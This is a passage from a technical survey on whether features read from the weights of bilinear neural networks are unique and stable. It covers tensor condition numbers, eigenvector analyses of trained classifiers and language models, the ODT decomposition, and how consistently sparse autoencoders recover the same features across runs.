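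The same problem arises when an analyst fits a few terms to a tensor that is only approximately low-rank. Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *A Condition Number for the Tensor Rank Decomposition*, complains that analysts too often stop once the fitting error is small. The terms then add up to nearly the right tensor, but each can still be far from the true term.

### The condition number

Suppose T is a sum of r rank-one terms, and we change each term slightly while keeping it rank-one. To first order, the possible changes to a term form a linear space, its tangent space. For a term built from unit vectors u, v and w, one basis tensor is uvw itself, which changes the term's size. Each of the others replaces one of u, v and w with a unit vector orthogonal to it, which changes the term's direction. If T is n by n by n, each term's basis is orthonormal and has 3n − 2 tensors.

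Now write every basis tensor as a column and join the columns from all the terms in one matrix U. If x lists the coordinates of the changes to all the terms, the tensor changes by Ux. The length of Ux is at least σ times the length of x, where σ is the smallest singular value of U. A small change of size ε in the tensor can therefore move the terms by at most about ε/σ, and in the worst direction it moves them by that much. (The movement of the terms is the square root of the sum of their squared changes.) The condition number is

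κ = 1/σ.

The minimum value of κ is 1, which occurs when the tangent spaces are mutually orthogonal. κ is infinite when the terms can move without changing the tensor to first order, as in e₁e₁c + e₂e₂c, where rotating the input vectors together leaves the tensor unchanged. The Jacobian test for continuous mixing shows only whether σ is zero, while κ also shows when σ is dangerously small.

Dewaele and colleagues point out that κ also applies when the changed tensor has no exact decomposition with r terms and the analyst fits the closest one by least squares. κ therefore covers approximately low-rank tensors, provided the fitting error is small.

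A finite condition number does not prove that a decomposition is unique. Vannieuwenhoven answers a published question on this point with an "unqualified no", because a tensor can have several isolated decompositions that are all stable. Generic 4 by 4 by 4 tensors of rank 6 are an example.

### Nearly parallel terms

The simplest case is aaa + bbb, where a and b are unit vectors in the plane. Each tangent space has four dimensions, so U is an 8 by 8 matrix. If c is the cosine of the angle between a and b, and c is not negative, the largest singular value of the 4 by 4 matrix of inner products between the two bases is

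ρ = c(1 − c² + √(1 − c² + c⁴)),

and κ = 1/√(1 − ρ). The last column of the following table gives the results. The two columns before it are for pairs of terms that are close in only one or two of their three vectors and orthogonal in the rest.

| Cosine | Angle | κ, one vector close | κ, two vectors close | κ, all three close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
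| 0.9 | 26° | 3.2 | 7.4 | 29.5 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 10 | 71 | 993 |

When the angle is small, halving it doubles κ if one pair of vectors is close, quadruples κ if two pairs are, and multiplies κ by eight if all three are. Two neurons that read similar inputs are therefore much easier to tell apart if they write to different output directions.

The worst change to aaa + bbb makes one term larger and the other smaller, and turns the vectors slightly to offset the effect on the sum. The directions change less than the sizes. When the cosine between a and b is 0.9, the corresponding factor for the directions alone is about 12 instead of 29.5.

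These numbers also hold for vectors with 512 entries. Any two terms fit into a 2 by 2 by 2 Tucker core, and Dewaele and colleagues prove that replacing a tensor with its core leaves κ unchanged, as long as the factor matrices have orthonormal columns. They had expected κ to fall, since compression restricts the noise to a smaller space. Compression does save time. For a 265 by 371 by 7 tensor with three terms, computing κ took 110 seconds directly and 6.9 milliseconds after compression.

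Nearly parallel terms also explain why some tensors have no best approximation. Consider the cubic

N(x₁ + x₂/N)³ − Nx₁³ = 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂²/N + x₂³/N².

As N grows, the sum of two terms approaches 3x₁²x₂, which takes three terms to write exactly. The two terms themselves grow without limit and almost cancel. At N = 1,000, κ is about 2.8 billion. An analyst who sees two huge terms with nearly the same directions and opposite signs should distrust both, even if the fit is good.

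Adding more terms never lowers κ, so the condition number of an entire layer is at least as large as that of any close pair in it, though the other neurons may still be stable. One remedy is to report the pair as a single block term. Dewaele and colleagues show that κ is 1 for any sum of blocks whose subspaces are orthogonal in every index, whatever the cores inside the blocks. If the two neurons of a close pair share a plane that is orthogonal to everything else, the block they form is perfectly stable even though the individual neurons are not.

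The condition number κ measures absolute changes and does not depend on the sizes of the terms, so a change of 0.01 can erase a term of size 0.01 even if κ is 1. Unlike the terms, κ also depends on the inner product. Any two independent vectors a and b become orthogonal in suitable coordinates, and in those coordinates aaa + bbb has a κ of 1.

### An infinite average

In *The Average Condition Number of Most Tensor Rank Decomposition Problems Is Infinite*, Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019) prove that the average condition number κ is infinite for random tensors with two terms. They draw the tensors from all those with two terms, with a density that falls off with the tensor's size like a Gaussian, and assume that decompositions with two terms are generically unique over the complex numbers.

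For r ≥ 3 terms, the conditions also require that every dimension be at least three and that generic uniqueness hold for r − 2 terms when each dimension is reduced by two. For 10 by 10 by 10 tensors, the uniqueness results of Chiantini and colleagues show that these conditions hold for up to 25 terms. As the dimensions grow, the conditions cover nearly every number of terms below the limit set by counting parameters.

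The proof focuses on pairs of nearly parallel terms that almost cancel. The terms can be huge while their sum has an ordinary size, so a density that depends only on the sum does little to make such pairs rare. Let δ be the distance between the two terms after scaling both to length 1 and ignoring their signs. Even allowing for how rarely two terms are that close, the average of κ includes the integral of 1/δ² near δ = 0, which is infinite. Since adding terms can't lower κ, the average is also infinite for larger sums.

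Beltrán and colleagues also ran experiments on five small formats in which r terms fill a region of the whole space of tensors. They drew tensors with independent Gaussian entries, computed each one's unique complex decomposition and kept those whose terms were real, until they had 100,000 per format. Above moderate values, the share of tensors with a condition number over x closely followed a curve of the form ax⁻ᵇ. The fitted curves give these values:

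| Format | Terms | κ exceeded by 10% of tensors | κ exceeded by 1% | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 2 | 16 | 430 | 0.69 |
| 3 × 3 × 2 | 3 | 110 | 3,500 | 0.66 |
| 4 × 4 × 2 | 4 | 420 | 15,000 | 0.64 |
| 5 × 5 × 2 | 5 | 1,300 | 45,000 | 0.64 |
| 5 × 4 × 3 | 6 | 4,300 | 150,000 | 0.65 |

The average is finite only if b is greater than 1. In the smallest format, raising the threshold tenfold makes exceeding it only about five times rarer, so the rarer tensors with larger κ contribute more to the average. Yet nine out of ten tensors of this format have a κ below 16, so a typical tensor can be easy to decompose even when the average is infinite. Beltrán and colleagues also note that their proof uses only a small subset of tensors. In the larger formats, ordinary tensors have a higher κ too, but all five formats are hard cases because they have as many terms as a unique decomposition allows.

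The directions of the terms are again more reliable than their sizes. Beltrán and colleagues prove that the average condition number of the directions is finite for two terms, and they conjecture that it is also finite for more. In the experiments, b was between 1.6 and 1.9 for directions. For the 5 by 4 by 3 format, the condition number that 1% of tensors exceed drops from about 150,000 to about 290 when only directions are measured. This suits interpretability researchers, who usually care more about what a feature responds to than about its exact strength.

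A freshly initialised layer follows a different distribution, because its factor matrices are drawn at random rather than the tensor itself. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) analyse this case in *On the Average Condition Number of Tensor Rank Decompositions*. They prove that the average κ is still infinite when one dimension is 2. For 7 by 7 by 2 tensors with seven terms, κ exceeds 10,000 in 10% of cases and 400,000 in 1%. They conjecture that the average is finite when all three dimensions are at least 3, at least for sufficiently few terms.

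Random factors rarely produce huge terms that cancel, so Beltrán and colleagues warn that tests on tensors built from them make decomposition look easier than it is. Trained layers follow neither distribution. Common training penalties on large weights probably discourage huge cancelling pairs, but training might also give several neurons similar roles. The theorems also don't cover the symmetrised tensor of a bilinear layer, so one has to measure κ for the layer in question.

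### Why two slices are not enough

Even when κ is small, an algorithm can introduce large errors. Jennrich's algorithm reduces a tensor to two weighted sums of its slices, a pair called a matrix pencil. The pencil is itself a tensor, with last dimension 2, and its condition number can be far larger than the original tensor's.

The 512 by 512 by 512 tensor e₁e₁e₁ + e₂e₂e₂ + …, with 512 terms, has a κ of 1 because the tangent spaces of its terms are all orthogonal. In the pencil, term i becomes eᵢeᵢ(pᵢ, qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are its coefficients in the two sums. The third vectors of all 512 terms then lie in one plane, so at least two of them are within 180/512 = 0.35 degrees of each other, ignoring signs. Because these two terms are close in their third vectors and orthogonal in the others, κ is at least 230. With random weights, the closest pair is typically less than a thousandth of a degree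 apart, and κ is above 100,000.

The same difficulty appears in the eigenvalues qᵢ/pᵢ, some of which nearly coincide. Rounding errors introduced after the reduction can then grow by a factor of 100,000, although the original problem would hardly have magnified them. According to Beltrán and colleagues, no direct algorithm had been proven numerically stable as of 2019, so they consider iterative methods indispensable. An analyst can still use the result of Jennrich's algorithm as the starting point for a least-squares fit to the whole tensor, where the original κ applies.

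### A robust version of Kruskal's theorem

The condition number only describes what happens near one decomposition. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan proved a version of Kruskal's theorem that also rules out decompositions far from that one when the tensor has small errors.

A robust k-rank can replace the k-rank. It is the largest k such that every set of k columns has its smallest singular value above a chosen threshold. In the section on Kruskal's theorem, changing one entry of a matrix from 0 to 0.001 raised its k-rank from 2 to 3. With a threshold of 0.01, the robust k-rank stays at 2, because the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.001) have a smallest singular value of about 0.0006.

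If the robust k-ranks of the three factors sum to at least 2r + 2, any other tensor with r terms that is close enough to T has nearly the same terms, apart from their order and the scaling of the vectors. The theorem requires a bound on the lengths of the vectors in both decompositions, which excludes pairs of huge terms that cancel. The permitted distance between the tensors shrinks only polynomially as the dimensions and the number of terms grow or the threshold falls. This is a strong result in theory, but it may allow far less noise than a real layer contains. Vannieuwenhoven uses robust identifiability as a technical requirement for defining his condition number, which measures changes in the factor vectors instead of the terms.

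The two approaches complement each other. A small κ means that small changes in the weights move the terms only slightly, and robust k-ranks can show that no unrelated set of terms fits nearly as well. But the robust k-ranks of a wide layer are hard to check, because the definition covers every set of k columns.

### Gaps between singular values

The singular vectors in a canonical form and the eigenvectors of a quadratic form are sensitive for another reason. Let a symmetric matrix have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ with unit eigenvectors v₁ and v₂. A small symmetric change E turns v₁ towards v₂ by about

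v₂ᵀEv₁ / (λ₁ − λ₂)

radians. The smaller the gap between the eigenvalues, the further the eigenvectors turn. If the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 1, off-diagonal entries of 0.001 turn the eigenvectors by 0.6 degrees. For the pair of matrices in the first section, where the gap was only 0.001, a change of the same size turned them by 45 degrees, too far for the formula to be accurate. Singular vectors behave in the same way when neighbouring singular values are close, and exactly equal values leave them undetermined.

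CP decompositions do not have this problem. The tensor 1.001e₁e₁e₁ + e₂e₂e₂ has two terms of almost the same size, but its condition number is 1. The stability of rank-one terms depends on the angles between them, whereas the stability of singular vectors depends on the gaps between singular values. A layer built from orthogonal features of equal strength is therefore the best case for a CP decomposition and the worst for an SVD. If two neurons are nearly parallel and the singular values are well separated, the SVD is stable, but it returns orthogonal directions that match neither neuron.

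Gaps between singular values are often small in large matrices. If the 512 singular values on a bond are evenly spread between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by about 0.002, and a change of about that size can thoroughly mix their vectors. The largest few values may be further apart, so their vectors can be reliable when the rest are not. The vectors for a cluster of close values also span a stable subspace, provided a clear gap separates the cluster from all the other values.

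### Measuring a trained layer

A sensible first step is to compute κ for each pair of neurons. A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs. Because κ is invariant under compression, each pair requires only an 8 by 8 matrix, which depends on the three cosines between the neurons' vectors. The largest pairwise κ is a lower bound on κ for the whole layer, and the neurons in that pair are hard to separate.

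The full condition number is harder to compute. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, U has 134 million rows and 3.1 million columns, which makes it too large to store. Compression doesn't help because there are more neurons than dimensions. But the entries of UᵀU are products of inner products between the neurons' vectors, so a program can multiply UᵀU by a vector in several billion operations without constructing the matrix. An iterative eigenvalue solver can find the smallest eigenvalue, σ², using only such multiplications, though it may converge slowly when σ is tiny. The largest entries of the corresponding eigenvector show which neurons can compensate for changes in one another.

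These calculations concern the weight tensor T. Measuring how well the layer's function determines the neurons requires the tangent spaces of the symmetrised terms instead. A neuron's two input vectors, l and r, can then be unstable even if its term is stable. For example, changing x₁² to x₁² − 0.0001x₂² gives (x₁ − 0.01x₂)(x₁ + 0.01x₂), so a change of 0.0001 in the quadratic form moves each input vector by 0.01. When l and r are exactly parallel, the tangent space loses dimensions and the usual formula doesn't apply.

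Finally, the analyst has to multiply κ by the size of a realistic change in the tensor, such as the change from rounding the weights or the difference between two late checkpoints of the same training run. If the tensor has size 10, two checkpoints differ by 0.01 and κ is 30, the terms could move by a total of about 0.3. In a layer of 2,048 roughly orthogonal terms of equal size, each term has size 0.22, so in the worst case this movement could replace one neuron's term completely. Random changes are seldom the worst case, so it also helps to add random changes of the expected size to the tensor, refit the terms starting from the original ones and record how far each neuron's term moves.

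## Features read from the weights of trained bilinear networks

Two groups have trained bilinear networks and read features from the weights alone. Pearce and colleagues analyse one layer at a time, using eigenvectors. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stack several layers into a tree and put it into canonical form. Both methods use orthogonality to choose a basis, so neither study tests whether a layer has a unique set of rank-one terms. They do show what these tensors contain after training, and how well an orthogonal basis describes it.

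### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

The analyst starts with an output direction u, which is a list of weights for the layer's outputs. Adding up the slices of the symmetrised tensor with these weights gives a symmetric matrix Q, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. It satisfies

u · y = xᵀQx,

so each entry of Q shows how strongly a pair of inputs acts on the chosen output. A symmetric matrix has orthonormal eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and in terms of these the output is

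u · y = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This sum contains no products of different eigenvectors, so one can study each eigenvector's contribution separately. Keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q of a given rank.

Because of the squares, v and −v are the same feature. An input that resembles v contributes as much as one that resembles −v, but an input that partly resembles both contributes little. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR.

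The method needs a meaningful direction u. In a classifier, the weights that produce a class's score are a natural choice. Without such a direction, one can look for the layer's most important outputs. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, suggested using a higher-order SVD for this. Pearce and colleagues tried a simple version, the flattened SVD mentioned earlier, on a digit classifier. The output direction with the largest singular value roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. They didn't find the results more interpretable than those for individual digits.

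### Handwritten digits and clothing

The main experiments use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In each network, a linear embedding maps the pixels to a hidden vector, a single bilinear layer transforms that vector, and a linear map produces ten class scores. The eigenvectors are directions in the hidden space, and the embedding weights turn them back into images.

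For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret, but they generally respond to strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors respond to local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

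A few eigenvectors are enough for classification. In their earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept ten per digit in a network of width 300 and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. In later experiments, they kept only a handful and lost about 0.01%.

The features are also similar between training runs. Over five runs, the cosine similarity between the top eigenvectors of two networks ranged from 0.8 to 0.9 across widths, and tended to be higher for wider networks. These cosines correspond to angles of 37 and 26 degrees, so the eigenvectors are clearly related but do not point in the same direction.

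Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect the classification by using them to build adversarial masks, patterns that cause errors when added to an image. An eigenvector is a poor mask on its own because it may also activate eigenvectors of other digits. They therefore took the ten most positive eigenvectors and calculated a pattern for each that activates it but none of the other nine. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the networks often mistook the altered images for a 3. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors influence the classification, although it doesn't show that they are the only suitable units.

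Labeling an eigenvector from the images can be misleading. In one network, the three inputs that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network still distinguished the two digits, probably because a negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and cancels the effect. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s of different slants in its positive and negative parts.

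The features also depend on regularisation during training. Without it, the top eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding noise during training removed these weights, and penalising large weights made the eigenvector images cleaner still. A network trained with both was about as accurate as one trained with neither, so networks with similar accuracy can have different features.

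MNIST is also an easy test, which may explain why so few eigenvectors are enough. Dooms and colleagues point out that linear models can solve it.

### A labelling rule with a known answer

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task from a public interpretability challenge, where the right answer is known. The network has to label an MNIST image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Other researchers had already worked out the rule from the original network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint. Since the eigenvector method doesn't apply to that architecture, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task.

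The output direction was the difference between the "true" and "false" scores. This gave a matrix with one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target picture. A single squared projection covers both halves of the rule, because the picture and its negative give projections of opposite sign and squaring removes the sign. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit details of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation. The network needed constant offsets to learn the threshold between the two labels.

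This shows that the method can recover a rule from the weights. It doesn't test the assumption of orthogonality, however, because a matrix with only one important eigenvector can be written as a single square in only one way. If the rule had instead been based on (a · x)² + (b · x)², for two similar pictures a and b of equal length, the eigenvectors would have been a + b and a − b rather than a and b.

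### Features of language models

For the language experiments, Pearce and colleagues trained a transformer with six bilinear layers and 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations before and after a bilinear layer, and used the directions of the output features as u.

They describe in detail one circuit that they say they cherry-picked. Its output feature is active after words such as "not" and "never", and it makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The largest entries of Q, written in terms of the input features, pair a negation feature with one that promotes negative words. Neither has much effect by itself. The network computes something close to a logical AND of the two, which changes the expected word from "bad" to "good" after a negation.

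The matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. If a and b are the projections of the input onto their eigenvectors, the output is approximately

0.62a² − 0.66b² = (0.79a + 0.81b)(0.79a − 0.81b).

The two factors on the right lie at about 45 degrees to the eigenvectors. This fits Pearce and colleagues' observation that a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so that their contributions cancel. The product is probably the better description, since one factor can stand for sentiment and the other for negation, while each eigenvector mixes the two. As an earlier section explained, a single product also determines its two factors without any assumption of orthogonality. The two eigenvectors give a fair but incomplete approximation of the feature. When the feature is active, its true activation correlates with the approximation at 0.66, rising to 0.76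 for large activations.

Pearce and colleagues then measured this for many features in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two. These figures are only for inputs on which the feature is active, and the correlations for inactive features are generally lower.

The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, they trained five autoencoders for increasingly long periods:

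| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Every row uses the same language model weights. The autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations almost equally well, but their output directions lead to very different conclusions about how simple the layer is. Training the autoencoders longer may find directions closer to the ones the layer really computes, and Pearce and colleagues suspect a hidden transition near convergence. The weights alone don't supply the features, because the choice of u comes from data.

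*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the same approach to image-processing layers in reinforcement learning networks, where each eigenvector is a small filter that the network applies at every position.

### What fixes the eigenvectors

The output direction and the requirement of orthogonality determine the eigenvectors up to sign, unless eigenvalues repeat. Eigenvectors are also unstable when their eigenvalues are close. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, the neurons compute x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). The top eigenvector is (0.97, 0.23) for the first output and (0.38, 0.92) for the second. These differ from each other and from the neurons' four input weight vectors.

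Changing the output direction can make the eigenvectors more specific to a word. In a one-layer language model, the eigenvectors for "swim" at first reflected grammar that would suit any verb. Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs from that of "swim", and the new eigenvectors responded to narrower contexts, such as stories about aquatic animals. The top eigenvector still combined the phrase "love to" with putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

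A classifier's interaction matrices are also ambiguous because the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores. Adding the same quadratic form to all ten scores changes all ten interaction matrices and their eigenvectors without changing any prediction. The difference between two scores, which Pearce and colleagues used for the labelling rule, is unaffected.

Orthogonality also depends on the basis of the hidden space. Suppose the bilinear layer computes h₁² − h₂², where h is the embedded input. If the embedding is the identity, the features are x₁ and x₂. Now replace the embedding with

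```
( 1.25  0.75 )
( 0.75  1.25 )
```

and leave the bilinear layer alone. The output is

(1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)² = x₁² − x₂²,

exactly as before. The eigenvectors in the hidden space haven't changed either, but the embedding turns them into different images. An analyst would report 1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ and 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, although the two networks compute the same function.

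Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, probably makes this less of a problem in practice. Among equivalent versions of a network, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is generally unique up to a rotation of the hidden space, much like the minimal canonical form of a tensor network. Rotations don't affect the images. In the example, the squared entries of the embedding sum to 2 in the original network and 4.25 in the altered one, so weight decay favours the original. It is safer to make the images themselves orthogonal by absorbing the embedding into Q before calculating the eigenvectors.

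Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the orthogonality of eigenvectors may limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large. A single feature could be split between several eigenvectors, or some eigenvectors might only make sense together. They suggest decomposing the tensor with sparse dictionary learning instead, which would not require orthogonal directions.

### From one layer to several

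One can apply the eigenvector method to a deep network by working backwards from the last layer. Each eigenvector of that layer serves as an output direction for the layer before it, which yields a new set of eigenvectors, and so on down to the input. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues did this for a two-layer digit classifier. The last layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit. For the digit 6, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue led back to sharp strokes typical of a 6, while the one with the negative eigenvalue led back to vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggest that the vague shapes lower the score of images that look only roughly like a 6.

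The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. With a width of 300, two layers give 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three layers give 27 million. Most of them may be negligible, but an analyst would still need a way to find the non-negligible ones.

Dooms and colleagues avoid this growth by choosing a single basis for each bond. Their networks, called χ-nets, consist of a linear embedding, several bilinear layers and a linear output map. They append a constant 1 to the input, which lets a three-layer network compute terms of any degree up to eight instead of only degree eight.

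Stacked bilinear layers form a tree that contains several copies of the earlier layers, because each layer uses its input twice (see the section on canonical forms). The copies share their weights, so a change of basis on one bond must also apply to all its copies. An analyst therefore needs only four bases for the 15 bonds in the tree of a three-layer network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same kind of tree in their measure of similarity between networks.

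The algorithm, called ODT, has three steps, which give it its name.

1. *Orthogonalisation* is the sweep for trees described earlier. It goes from the input to the output, makes each layer orthonormal and moves the remaining matrix into both inputs of the next layer, until everything that isn't orthonormal is in the output map.
2. *Diagonalisation* goes from the output back to the input. For each bond, the algorithm forms the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between the effects that the bond's directions have on the whole tree tensor. The orthonormal layers below the bond and in other branches cancel out, so only the layers above it matter. The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix are the new basis.
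3. *Truncation* removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues from every copy of the bond.

For example, let the first layer compute z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₁² + x₂², and let the second compute 2z₁² − 2z₁z₂ + 5z₂². Orthogonalisation replaces z₁ and z₂ with q₁ = x₁² and q₂ = x₂². The matrix of the second layer changes accordingly:

```
(  2  -1 )     becomes     ( 5  4 )
( -1   5 )                 ( 4  5 )
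```

The Gram matrix is the square of the new matrix,

```
( 41  40 )
( 40  41 )
```

with eigenvalues 81 and 1. The singular values on the bond are the square roots, 9 and 1, and the new basis directions are q₁ + q₂ and q₁ − q₂, up to scale. Written in this basis, the output is

4.5(x₁² + x₂²)² + 0.5(x₁² − x₂²)².

If we remove the weaker direction, 4.5(x₁² + x₂²)² remains. At x = (1, 0), the output falls from 5 to 4.5, and at x = (1, 1) it stays at 18.

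An SVD of the first layer alone would give singular values of 1.6 and 0.6, which would be much less reason to drop a direction. It can't account for the second layer using one combination nine times as strongly as the other.

Dooms and colleagues also prove a bound on the truncation error. If the truncation discards a small enough share of the Gram matrix on each bond, the relative error of the whole tree tensor stays below a chosen threshold. The bound doesn't cover the classification loss, which they leave for later work. The running time grows with the fourth power of the width and linearly with the depth. Memory is the tighter limit, because the number of entries in a layer's tensor is the cube of the width, or about 69 billion for a width of 4,096.

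### House numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that is harder than MNIST. They converted the images to greyscale and trained χ-nets with a width of 256, along with ordinary ReLU networks for comparison:

| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

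The χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate at every depth, although the paper describes the accuracies as equal. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) tries to close such gaps with an activation meant to match SwiGLU while keeping the weight structure that makes bilinear layers interpretable.

In the three-layer χ-net, ODT could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions without lowering the accuracy, and about 90% with only a small drop. Dooms and colleagues also compared the effective dimension of each bond, which counts strong directions fully and weak ones hardly at all, with the result of applying the SVD to each layer separately:

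| Bond, from input to output | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network as a whole uses only a few directions on each bond, even though no layer looks simple by itself. This is a strong argument against looking for features by analysing layers in isolation.

Much of the contrast between ODT and SVD comes from the constant input, which is so strong that it hides the other directions. Without it, the effective dimension under ODT is about 14 on every bond, still far below the SVD figures. Dooms and colleagues also call the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix singular values, but these eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. Squaring makes strong directions stand out more, so the table exaggerates the difference if they used the squares only for ODT.

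In the first two layers, products with the constant make up about 90% of the size of the weights, so these layers are mostly linear. The last layer is denser and does most of the multiplying. Dooms and colleagues therefore traced the top eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting images look like typical digits. The directions nearest the input resemble local edges or rough digits.

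The experiment is a weak test for deep networks. A one-layer χ-net is only 1.6 points less accurate than a three-layer one, so the extra layers contribute little and a method for single layers is nearly enough. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complex interactions to be harder to interpret.

The 90% figure also depends on the units of the pixel values. If we multiply these values by 255 and keep the function the same, the weights for single pixels shrink by a factor of 255 and those for products of two pixels by 255², so products with the constant dominate even more. The features could change too, since canonical forms depend on the scale of the inputs. Dooms and colleagues are working on a version that uses the statistics of the data.

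### CP decompositions of trained weights

No published study appears to have read features from a CP or block-term decomposition of a trained bilinear layer. The August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues describes three substantial interpretability projects based on tensors, none of which decomposes trained weights into unique terms. They are the eigenvector method; PolySAE, which adds products of features to sparse autoencoders; and TensorLens, which represents an entire transformer as a single tensor that depends on the input.

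Engineers have used CP decompositions on trained networks for purposes other than interpretation. Tarasov and colleagues' method TRAWL stacks weight matrices of a language model into a tensor and decomposes it to compress the model and reduce noise. In image networks, the weights of a convolutional layer already form a tensor with four indices. *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition* (2014) replaces this tensor with a sum of a few rank-one terms and then trains the whole network further. The extra training changes the terms, which would matter if the goal were interpretation rather than speed.

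These attempts often run into the cancelling terms described in the previous section. *Stable Low-rank Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reports that standard algorithms produced terms whose sizes diverged for most of the networks it examined. For a layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the terms became larger and more sensitive to small changes as more terms were added. *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) mentions the same instability.

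The closest work to a study of CP features is *Tensor decomposition to Compress Convolutional Layers in Deep Learning* (2020). It builds convolutional layers from five rank-one terms and shows which parts of MNIST digits and defect images each term picks out. The network has this form from the start, so the terms are its weights. The paper does not examine whether other terms would compute the same function.

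The neurons of a bilinear layer also give a decomposition of its weight tensor T, with one term per neuron. For the digit classifier of width 300, random weights would have k-ranks of 300, 300 and 10. These sum to 610, more than the 602 that Kruskal's theorem requires, so the decomposition of T would be unique. The layer's function contains less information than T. For random weights with 300 inputs and 10 outputs, the formula of Blomenhofer and Casarotti guarantees that the function determines the weights of up to 133 neurons, while a parameter count allows up to 742. Whether the function determines the weights of 300 neurons remains open.

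The truncation results suggest that even a positive answer would be of limited use. Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits give 100 squares, which a bilinear layer with 100 neurons can compute. These squares preserve nearly all the accuracy, so most of the 300 neurons are close to redundant, and when a layer has redundant neurons, its set of neurons is not unique. A more promising experiment would fit about 100 neurons to the trained layer, because the theorem guarantees uniqueness at that number for almost all weights. One could then check whether repeated fits return the same neurons and whether their weights are easier to interpret than the eigenvectors.

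## Whether the same features return in a second run

An analyst can look for the same features again by decomposing the same trained network a second time, with another algorithm or random starting point, or by training a new network on the same task and decomposing that. Uniqueness theorems apply to the first case, but they apply to the second only if both networks compute exactly the same function, which practically never happens in separate training runs. If the two tensors are only very close, a small condition number is also necessary for the terms to be similar.

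When two decompositions of the same network give different features, the network can't be the cause, so either the method allows more than one decomposition or its algorithm stopped at a local optimum. When two networks have different features, they may have learned different computations. The eigenvectors of digit classifiers were similar across five training runs, but this is evidence about training, not about whether the decomposition is unique.

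Nobody appears to have published repeated CP decompositions of a trained bilinear layer, so most of the evidence on the first kind of repetition comes from sparse autoencoders.

### One network, several dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It approximates the original vector by adding up one direction per feature, weighted by these strengths. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so one can fit several autoencoders to the same network with different seeds and compare their features.

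In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two autoencoders with 32,768 features each to one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the two sets of features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the vectors that detect the features and once for the vectors that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features each, fitted to the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

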